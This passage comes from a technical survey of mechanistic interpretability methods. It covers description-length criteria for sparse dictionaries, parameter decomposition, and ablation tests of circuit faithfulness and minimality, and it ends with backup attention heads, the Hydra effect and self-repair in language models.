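where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data $x$, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score. In other words, no small number of edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol, gives a higher score.

A dictionary with a dead latent fails this test. Deleting the latent changes no prediction on the data, so accuracy stays the same, complexity falls, and the score rises. The original dictionary was therefore not at a local maximum.

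Whether to keep a latent that fires depends on which data the explanation should account for. Braun, Taylor and colleagues showed that some latents help to rebuild the activation but hardly affect the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the activations of such latents as effectively free parameters. Deleting such a latent raises the score if the data are the network's outputs, but if the data are the activations, the latent improves accuracy and may be worth keeping.

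Whether a latent is worth keeping also depends on the amount of data. The latent in the earlier example fires once in a million tokens and lowers the prediction loss by 5 nats, or about 7.2 bits, each time. Over 10 million tokens it lowers the loss by about 72 bits in total, far less than the 6,144 bits needed to describe its direction. The total reduction reaches 6,144 bits only after about 850 million tokens. An auditor with a small sample would therefore delete a latent that has a large effect whenever it fires.

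The criterion is also vague about duplicates, because it leaves open how many edits count as "small". In the French network, latents B and C share the word detector's contribution equally. Deleting C alone makes the reconstruction worse, so a researcher also has to double B's strength to get a shorter explanation with the same accuracy. If only a single edit counts as small, the duplicate could pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as an open question how to ensure that SAE explanations are hard to vary.

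### Short proofs about a network

Compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, test an explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network on a task. The researcher writes a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns this guaranteed minimum. A good explanation gives a tight guarantee, close to the network's real accuracy, and a compact proof, which takes little computation to check.

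The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. For a hypothetical network that reads three whole numbers between 1 and 100 and outputs the largest, this takes a million runs. The guarantee is exact, but the proof uses no understanding of the network. If a researcher finds that the network compares numbers in pairs, and that each comparison works independently of the third number, the proof has to cover only 10,000 pairs.

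An unneeded part in the explanation makes such a proof longer without improving the guarantee. Leaving out a part that matters makes the guarantee weaker, because the proof must then assume the most damage that part could do. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi report, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees and shorter proofs.

This test connects simplicity to something a computer can check, so it is stricter than counting latents. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks, where superposition adds noise. A feature stored in superposition slightly disturbs many others, and a proof has to assume that these disturbances could all point the same way, even if they usually cancel out.

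### Breaking up the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the preference for short explanations to a network's weights instead of its activations. It treats all the weights as one list of numbers, $\theta$. It then tries to find parameter components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each a list of the same length, that add up to $\theta$, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attribution-based version derived from the minimum description length principle. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and trains them so that their combined output matches the original network's. Another penalty keeps each component simple by reducing the number of independent directions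 that its weight matrices read from and write to.

They tested it on the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components matched the weights for individual features with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6 percent too small. In another toy network, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of a second function. They started with 130 components because some died during training, so a method designed to give short descriptions can also leave dead parts, though here they are easy to discard.

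*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims, but instead of relying on gradient estimates, it trains a second network to predict which components the original network can do without on each input. It tests these predictions during training by removing random amounts of the components predicted to be unneeded. This made the method easier to scale, but random tests can miss the most damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that, after training with random removals alone, a deliberate search could find removals that made the output worse than random.

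Their successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes that search in training. It divides each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $u_c v_c^\top$. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) puts it, such a part reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. On each input, subcomponent $c$ has a predicted importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

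$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training uses some values of $r_c$ drawn at random and others chosen to change the output as much as possible, and requires the output to stay close to the original in both cases. It also penalises high importances, so a subcomponent counts as important only if it is needed to preserve the output.

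Unlike the L1 penalty on an SAE, a penalty on the number of important subcomponents discourages splitting one function into exact copies. Suppose a subcomponent $w$ writes the French direction, and a decomposition replaces it with four copies, one each for news, fiction, recipes and legal documents. On a recipe, only the recipe copy is supposed to be important, but the other three can be at any strength up to 1, so the total can be four times too large, which ruins the output. If each copy instead has a quarter of $w$'s strength, French text always needs all four, and the penalty counts four important subcomponents rather than one.

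Another penalty separates unrelated functions that share a subcomponent. It grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is important, so one that is important on half of all inputs receives a larger penalty than two that are each important on a quarter combined. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate this by description length, since errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more harm, so its weights must be stated more accurately, which takes more bits.

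Unlike a simple search for the shortest list, VPD keeps parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so the search could leave both out. But removing only one changes the output, so VPD counts both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive. It used about 205 at each position in the text. They then varied the number available from half to four times as many. The number alive, counted here as those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In the transcoders they tested for comparison, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

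In the largest VPD run, about 96 percent of the subcomponents were unused. This suggests that the method stopped adding parts when more weren't needed, although so many dead latents in an SAE would suggest that training had gone wrong. The result is good evidence that VPD avoids much of the splitting that comes from making a dictionary wider, though it comes from the method's own developers and one small language model.

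The evidence is weaker that the live subcomponents are a complete account of the network. When only the important subcomponents were kept, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training computation. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents also changed the output a great deal. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, and 40.2 after 320 steps.

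### If the network is not simple

All these methods assume that a network has a short and accurate explanation, but it might not. Training rewards a network for good predictions, whether or not anyone can describe its workings briefly, and its behaviour could depend on a very large number of small contributions. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires networks to be modular, with different parts doing different things on different inputs.

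They also describe a case where a short explanation is inaccurate in principle. A network in superposition can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 such circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Together they typically add or subtract about 0.3. If someone removes only the circuits with a negative effect, the remaining ones add about 5. The inactive circuits therefore play some part in producing the output, which depends on their noise roughly cancelling out.

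Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a description without these circuits is much shorter and still mostly faithful. It predicts correctly in almost all cases that people care about, because few people would ever remove exactly that set of circuits on that input. When they evaluate a decomposition, the search must use the same removals on every text in a batch, so it can find faults that affect many texts but has little opportunity to exploit noise specific to one. During training, the search instead carries its removals over from one batch to the next and keeps adjusting them, which takes less computation.

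They also suggest a decomposition with adjustable detail, where a user could choose between a short approximate description and a longer one that recovers the network's full performance. This would make a network's simplicity measurable. A short description of a simple network should be nearly as accurate as the full one, while for a more complicated network accuracy should keep improving as the description gets longer. The gap between 2.71 and 2.94 means the present short description leaves out something the model uses, but the cause could be either a complicated model or an imperfect method.

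The reply is convincing for someone who wants to predict ordinary behaviour, but less so for an auditor, who may be looking for the rare case that a short description leaves out. Counting weights also measures simplicity only indirectly. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short description of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of the computation, since a few simple parts can interact in complicated ways.

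## Testing whether each part of a circuit is needed

A short description of a network can still include a part that is not needed for the behaviour. Researchers check for such parts in a circuit by ablating them. The result depends on what they replace the part with and which other parts are still working when they remove it.

### The test procedure

The researcher starts with a behaviour and a set of inputs that elicit it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

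The next step is to choose a measure of performance. Wang and colleagues used the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, as in the earlier GPT-2 experiment. Across 100,000 sentences, this margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time.

Let $M$ be the full network and $C$ a circuit. To run the circuit alone, the researcher runs the network but replaces the output of every component outside $C$. Let $F(C)$ be the average margin in this run and $F(M)$ the average margin of the full network. Comparing the two shows how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves. (In the earlier formulas, $F$ stood for the later layers; here it is a score.) The circuit of Wang and colleagues consisted of 26 attention heads. They left all MLP blocks running, although GPT-2 could not do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer. Their tests therefore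 show only which attention heads the behaviour needs.

A circuit's parts can also be edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Removing an edge replaces that output only for the receiving component. An attention head can therefore be necessary even if most of its edges are not.

An average score can hide errors. If the network has a margin of 3.5 on every sentence, a circuit with a margin of 1 on half of them and 6 on the rest has the same average. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid this by squaring the difference between the circuit and the network on each example before averaging. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a forum post, argues more generally that criteria for circuits that sound reasonable in words can give counterintuitive results when written as formulas.

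### What replaces a removed part

To test whether a part is needed, researchers usually replace its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The other input is often a corrupted one that resembles the original but has a different right answer. Each replacement can lead to a different conclusion about the same parts.

Suppose the margin of "Mary" over "John" is the sum of contributions from three parts of a circuit. The first adds a constant, the second depends on which name is correct, and the third depends on the length of the sentence. The corrupted sentence is the same length as the original, but its correct answer is "John".

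| Part | Contribution on this input | Average | On the corrupted input | Loss with zero | Loss with average | Loss with corrupted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right name | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sentence length | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If a part counts as needed when removing it lowers the margin by at least 1.5, then the offset and the length signal count as needed under zero ablation, but only the length signal does under mean ablation. When parts are replaced with corrupted values, only the name signal counts as needed, and it is the only part that indicates which name the network should choose.

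Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead replaced a component's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. This preserved the grammar but removed the clue that one name occurs twice. An average over their ordinary test sentences would have kept that clue, because all of them repeat a name.

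*Explaining the Explainer* (Van Breda and Acar, 2026) compares replacement values on a network that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. Van Breda and Acar searched for circuits that make the network write a logarithm, and judged each circuit by the network's accuracy. The circuit they found had 50 components when the replacements were average values, 84 when they were averages over several corrupted inputs, and 70 when they came from a single corrupted input with an exponential in place of the logarithm.

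They also replaced every component under study at once. The sine operator was never among the network's three most likely next symbols when the replacements were average values, but it was among them 70 percent of the time when the values came from an input that had a cosine instead. The addition operator was in the top three 99 percent of the time with values averaged over several corrupted inputs, because the network tends to write addition by default. If a behaviour survives when all the components are replaced, its survival when only some are replaced is no evidence that those components are unneeded. This check takes little work and should come before any test of individual parts.

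Shi and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-2 small. On the task with two names, and on one that requires completing a date range with a later year, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted values did more damage than replacing the whole network's. Zero ablation did not produce this result. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concludes that the type of ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform, and therefore which circuit is best. Under a more precise procedure, the circuit of Wang and colleagues was much less faithful than they had reported.

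One response is to require that a circuit work for a range of replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this by joining the circuit and the full network into one network. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, then checks that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every replacement value the full network could produce on a given range of inputs.

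In four small image-recognition networks, circuits found with zero ablation passed this check in 38 to 58 percent of cases, and those found with mean ablation passed in 33 to 63 percent. Circuits built to pass the check were about the same size. For handwritten digits, they had 17 neurons on average, compared with 20 for zero ablation. But finding one took about 12 minutes on average, instead of a fraction of a second.

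### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. It is faithful if

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. For their 26 heads the difference was 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87 percent of the network's margin.

Faithfulness does not show that the circuit includes everything the network uses. Suppose a network contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either chain works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that lists only $C_1$ omits half of the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires that

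$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

be small for every set $K$ of parts in $C$, where $C \setminus K$ means $C$ without the parts in $K$. If $C = C_1$ and $K = C_1$, the circuit has nothing left and fails, but the network still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The large difference reveals the missing chain.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and found only small differences. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the difference most. This search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full margin, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

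A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the network's average margin. This was closer than the fuller circuit came, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler one. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Van Breda and Acar use "complete" in a narrower sense. They call a circuit complete if removing all of it from the network makes the behaviour disappear, which roughly corresponds to the single case $K = C$. Of their 28 circuits, 13 met this condition and their versions of faithfulness and minimality.

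The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues is easy to misread. It does not ask whether removing a part $v$ harms the intact circuit. It requires that for every $v$ in $C$ there be some set $K$ of other parts of $C$ for which

$$\big|F\big(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})\big)-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

is large. In other words, $v$ must matter after the researcher has already removed $K$. In the network with two chains, take $C$ to be both chains together. Removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing, because $C_2$ still gives the right answer. If $K = C_2$, removing the same component destroys the behaviour, so the component counts as needed.

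The two detectors in the French network pass for the same reason. Latents B and C also pass, even though they are exact copies. When A and C are removed, only B keeps the network writing French. The criterion excludes parts that never matter, but it does not detect duplicates.

For each of their heads, Wang and colleagues found a set $K$ that gave a difference of at least 1 percent of the full margin, or about 0.036. For most heads, removing the other heads with the same role was enough, but some needed a more carefully chosen $K$. The criterion requires only one successful $K$, and each of the 26 heads has about 34 million possible choices. A part can therefore pass easily, because the cutoff is low and there are many sets to search.

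### Four meanings of "minimal"

Other researchers define minimality by what can be removed from a circuit while it remains faithful. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of this definition, from weakest to strictest. Their definitions allow any yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within a tolerance.

A network with seven components shows how the versions differ. On one input, the components contribute

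$$m=2,\quad a=3,\quad b=-3,\quad d=1,\quad e=1,\quad f=-2,\quad z=0,$$

so the network outputs 2. Removing a component sets its contribution to zero, and a circuit counts as faithful if its output is within 0.5 of the network's.

| Version | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why it fails the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful | $\{m,z\}$ | $z$ can go |
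| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it unfaithful | $\{m,a,b\}$ | $a$ and $b$ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts makes it unfaithful | $\{d,e\}$ | $\{m\}$ has fewer parts |
| Cardinal-minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts | $\{m\}$ | |

The circuit $\{m,a,b\}$ outputs 2. Without $m$ it outputs 0, without $a$ it outputs −1, and without $b$ it outputs 5, so removing one part at a time suggests that all three are needed. Only removing $a$ and $b$ together shows that $m$ alone is enough. The minimality test of van Breda and Acar removes components one at a time from the isolated circuit, so it corresponds to local minimality.

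We learn very little about a circuit from knowing that it is quasi-minimal. Even the full network of seven components is quasi-minimal, because removing $m$ changes the output from 2 to 0.

Removing components one at a time is also a poor way to search for a small circuit here. A researcher who starts with all seven components and drops any whose removal leaves the output at 2 will drop only $z$, whatever order they try them in. They end up with six components when one would be enough. The problem was milder in van Breda and Acar's experiments, where a search that removed components one at a time returned larger circuits overall than their own method, which evaluates many combinations at once. Two of the larger circuits also failed on new equations.

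Testing for completeness would not reveal the problem. In a network that only adds up its parts' contributions, $F(M\setminus K)$ and $F(C\setminus K)$ differ by the total contribution of the parts outside $C$. That total is zero for any circuit that outputs exactly 2, so $\{m\}$, $\{d,e\}$ and $\{m,a,b\}$ are all complete.

Whether $\{m\}$ is also the best explanation depends on the other inputs. If $a$ and $b$ cancel on every input, omitting both does not make predictions worse. But if $b$ is inactive on some inputs and everything else stays the same, the network outputs 5 on those inputs, while the circuit $\{m\}$ still outputs 2. All four versions of minimality depend on which inputs are tested.

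Some definitions deliberately keep redundant parts. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) look for the smallest set $H$ of attention heads such that restoring any $K$ heads in the set brings the network's performance above a threshold. In their experiments on Gemma-9B, $K$ was 10 and the threshold was a quarter of the way from the performance without the candidate heads to that of the full network. If $H$ has more than 10 heads, removing any one of them does not bring performance below the threshold, so $H$ is not even locally minimal in the sense of Hadad and colleagues. The definition must also separately require that the network perform poorly without $H$. Otherwise any 10 heads would satisfy it, because restoring all 10 gives back the full network.

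### What each guarantee costs

Stronger guarantees take more tests of faithfulness. For a network of 1,000 components, the results that Hadad and colleagues prove imply roughly these numbers:

| Guarantee | Method | Tests for 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Binary search | About 10 |
| Locally minimal | Repeated passes of single removals | Up to about 500,000 |
| Subset-minimal | One pass, if adding parts never breaks faithfulness | 1,000 |
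| Cardinal-minimal | Testing every circuit | $2^{1000}$ |

The binary search puts the components in a list and tests the circuit with different numbers of them removed from the start. The circuit is faithful with none removed and unfaithful with all removed, so there must be a point where removing one more component makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range.

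The repeated passes test each remaining component in turn and start again after any removal. They stop when no single component can be removed, so the resulting circuit is locally minimal by definition. The seven-component network shows why a locally minimal circuit may not be subset-minimal.

The shortcut for subset-minimality relies on monotonicity, which means that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. Suppose a pass keeps a component because removing it made the circuit unfaithful. After that, the pass only removes components. If the smaller circuit were faithful without the kept component, adding back everything removed since the test would also give a faithful circuit, but the test found that same circuit unfaithful. Similarly, if a group of components could be removed without making the circuit unfaithful, so could any single member of the group, so checking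 single components is enough.

Ordinary tests of faithfulness need not be monotonic, because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the example, $\{m\}$ is faithful, but $\{m,a\}$ outputs 5 and is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their test over a range of replacement values is monotonic if the range includes every value the components take on the tested inputs, and any combination of allowed values for different components is also allowed. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces an arbitrary allowed value with the component's real one. The smaller circuit already had to work with that real value, so the larger circuit is also faithful.

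For cardinal-minimality, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can omit entirely. Suppose a network needs component $r$ and also needs either $p$ or $q$. Then $\{r\}$ and $\{p,q\}$ are blocking sets, and every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each. The smallest selections that do so are $\{r,p\}$ and $\{r,q\}$, which are also the smallest faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest selections containing a member of every blocking set are always the smallest faithful circuits when the test is monotonic.

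One algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records each set whose removal breaks faithfulness as a blocking set. At each stage, it computes the smallest selection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this selection, so its size is a lower bound. If the selection is itself faithful, it is a cardinal-minimal circuit.

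The experiments stopped at triples, and some circuits from the simple one-pass search matched this bound in size, which proves they were the smallest possible. The binary search was faster but found larger circuits. These proofs are practical only for small networks because each test requires a verifier, and verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Comparing an edge with random additions

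For language models, researchers usually have to judge parts by measured effects, and then they need to decide how large an effect must be. The 1 percent that Wang and colleagues reported has no obvious justification. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replace the fixed cutoff with a comparison. They measure the effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ as

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb E\,\big|s(C(x),y)-s(C_{-e}(x),y)\big|,$$

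where $s$ is the score on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. Taking the absolute value on each example prevents gains and losses from cancelling.

They compare this effect with the effects of removing edges that the circuit presumably does not need. They do not yet know which existing edges are unneeded, so they create new ones by adding a random path from the network's input to its output. They then remove one of the new edges and record the effect. They do this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others.

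The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge has a larger effect than more than 90 percent of these random removals. If the researchers reject this hypothesis, they count the edge as unneeded. For example, an edge would fail if removing it had a larger effect than only 85 percent of 10,000 random removals. Because they test many edges, the researchers divide the permitted error rate of 5 percent by the number of edges, which makes it harder to call any one edge unneeded. A circuit is minimal by this test if none of its edges fails.

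Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from written instructions, so their true circuits were known, and both passed. Two small circuits in toy language models also passed, one that continues repeated sequences and one that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, including the one from Wang and colleagues, failed.

To see how much of each failing circuit was unneeded, the researchers removed its edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The circuit for date ranges stayed equally faithful after losing about half of its edges, and the circuit for names after losing about 20 percent. Cumulative removal is stronger evidence that edges are unneeded than the test itself, because it rules out that the edges were only compensating for one another's removal on this task.

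The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, because a head may be needed for only some of its connections. The methods also differed. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads after removing others and used averages, while Shi and colleagues tested edges in the intact circuit and used corrupted values.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The circuit for Python documentation passed, yet Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of its edges without affecting faithfulness. Random additions to that circuit had almost no effect, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to pass. The test checks whether an edge does more than a random addition, but such an edge may still do too little to be worth including in an explanation.

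### Circuits small enough to test every subset

Testing every subset is possible only for very small circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one with 68 has about $3 \times 10^{20}$. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes circuits small enough to test by changing the network. The method ranks the edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour, removes up to 30 percent of them, and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original network's output. It accepts each cut only if accuracy and general language ability stay within 5 percent of their starting values. Removed edges carry corrupted values rather than zeros, because zeros could disturb the network simply by being unlike its usual values.

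The experiments covered four behaviours in eight language models. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best method for unchanged networks in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the added weights, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 cases. Much of the reduction in size therefore comes from changing the network, and the original network may need connections that the altered one does not. The circuits gave the same answer as the original network on a median of 96.5 percent of test examples, but matching outputs do not show that the internal computation is the same.

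Removing a whole circuit showed that the behaviour depended on it. On the task with two names, median accuracy fell from 99 to 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Removing the same number of random edges left accuracy at 98 percent.

Removing edges one at a time gave very different results. Senthil Kumar counted an edge as individually necessary if accuracy fell by at least 5 percentage points without it. The median share of such edges ranged from 2.5 to 15 percent, depending on the behaviour. In circuits with at most eight edges the median was 100 percent, while in the largest circuit for Python documentation no edge met this threshold. In circuits of similar accuracy from unchanged networks, the median share was zero. A researcher who deleted every edge that failed this test would delete all or most of a large circuit, including edges that the behaviour depends on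 in combination.

Senthil Kumar tested all 5,952 edge subsets of 19 circuits with at most 13 edges each. Eleven circuits had no smaller faithful subset, so they were subset-minimal. They may not be cardinal-minimal, because a smaller faithful circuit could use edges that the method had already discarded. Seven of the remaining eight had one to three removable edges.

The exception had 12 edges, although 3 were enough. Senthil Kumar attributes such excess to accuracy staying flat over many cuts and then falling sharply, which can make the search stop too early. The search also considers only the lowest-ranked edges at each step, so it can miss a removable combination that includes a higher-ranked edge. The subset-minimal circuits had a median of 3 edges, compared with 6.5 for the others, so larger circuits were more likely to contain unneeded edges, even within this narrow range of sizes.

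Senthil Kumar also looked for interactions by removing edges in pairs. Let $\Delta_i$ be the loss of accuracy from removing edge $i$ alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the loss from removing $i$ and $j$ together. The edges interact if

$$\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_i-\Delta_j$$

differs from zero. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs everything, so the difference is positive. If the behaviour needs both, removing either one already costs everything and removing the second adds nothing, so the difference is negative. An interaction can therefore indicate redundancy or the opposite, depending on its sign.

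Across 48 runs and 169,476 removals, every circuit contained at least one pair of interacting edges, including circuits with only three edges. The median number of interacting partners per edge was 7.4. Adding up the effects of removing each edge alone would therefore give the wrong total for the circuit, even when every edge is necessary.

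## Backup components that single removals miss

Removing two parts together can show that either one is enough for a behaviour, but not whether both were working in the intact network or one started working only after the other was removed.

### Active copies and dormant backups

Suppose a network outputs 1 if it shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. In one version, components A and B both write the same signal on every run, and later layers need only one copy. In another, A writes the signal, and B writes it only when A does not.

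| Intervention | Output if both write | Output if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original output | 1 | 0 |

The four rows that involve only removals are the same for both versions. The last row differs because B originally output the signal in one version and nothing in the other.

Philosophers call the first arrangement overdetermination, meaning an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. They call the second preemption, because A acts before B is needed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies both terms to neural networks. It argues that overdetermination is very common in them, because many neurons in one layer are likely to have similar effects, and it classifies backup components as cases of preemption.

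The but-for test fails in both arrangements. It counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither A nor B passes, although together they are responsible for the output. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) examines a theory by Halpern and Pearl that also considers partial interventions, which leave some variables undisturbed. Holding B at its original output is one such intervention, and it identifies A as the cause when B is a backup. The paper also shows that the boundary between overdetermination and preemption depends on the theory of causation.

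The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, handles redundancy differently. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. Add the $p$ parts to an empty network in some order $\pi$, and let $S_j^\pi$ be the parts added before part $j$. The credit for $j$ is its average contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_j^\pi\cup\{j\})-v(S_j^\pi)\big].$$

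Two parts can be added in two orders. In each order, the first part raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so A and B each get an average credit of 1/2. This is better than the zero credit both get from single removals. But the formula uses only the outputs for different sets of parts, and those outputs are the same in both versions, so a dormant backup gets as much credit as the component that produced the output.

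### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups are in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for completing sentences with two names. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Eight other heads normally do little of this copying but take over when a researcher removes the name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these heads compensate. When they set the name movers' outputs to zero on sentences of a single pattern, the margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each group separately.

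To check that the backups caused the compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is the intervention in the last row of the table above, so the result is direct evidence of preemption. The case is less clear-cut than the invented one, though, because the backups already contributed something before the removal.

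### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, had led GPT-2 small to compensate for removed components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

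The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared two measures of how much each layer mattered to the score of the model's most likely next token. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to this score, with every other layer held at its normal output. The total effect is the change in the score when later layers can respond to the replacement.

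On most prompts and at most layers, the direct effect of removing a layer was larger than the total effect, even though the removal also takes away information that later layers would use. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

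Late MLP blocks responded differently. In the intact model, they often lower the score of the most likely token, partly cancelling what attention layers have added, and they lower it less when an attention layer adds less. For example, if a layer adds 2 to a score and a later block subtracts 1.4 in response, removing the layer also removes the subtraction. The score then falls by only 0.6, even though no other component has taken over the layer's function.

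In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Their shares varied with depth, and after removals at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks erasing less. A large gap between direct and total effect is therefore not enough to show that the network has a backup.

### How complete and how regular the repair is

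The experiments above used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens of its training data, and they tested several other models too. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured self-repair as

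$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Self-repair is the actual change in the correct next token's score when a head is removed, minus the change expected from losing the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it restored only part of the lost score. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost no self-repair, and on others the score rose above its original value after the head was removed. An average such as "70 percent" is therefore a poor guide to any particular prediction.

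Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head tends to make the activation smaller, so dividing by its size leaves the remaining contributions larger. Let $s$ be the size before the removal and $s'$ the size after it. If no later head or MLP block responds,

$$\Delta\text{score}=\Big(\frac{s}{s'}-1\Big)\text{score}+\frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and $s/s'$ is 1.02, then removing the head subtracts 0.51 while rescaling the original score adds 0.30. The score falls by only 0.21, so a 2 percent change in size hides more than half of the loss.

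In many layers, this effect made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as a rough indication because the ratios are so unstable. The replacement value also mattered. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the activation shrank on 91 percent when the replacement came from other text and on all of them when it was zero.

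Removing a component can itself create some of the apparent redundancy, even when neither the SAE nor the trained network contains a backup component. The removal changes the size of the activation, and that change alone makes the remaining components look stronger. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation fixed during a removal, or avoiding replacement with zero.

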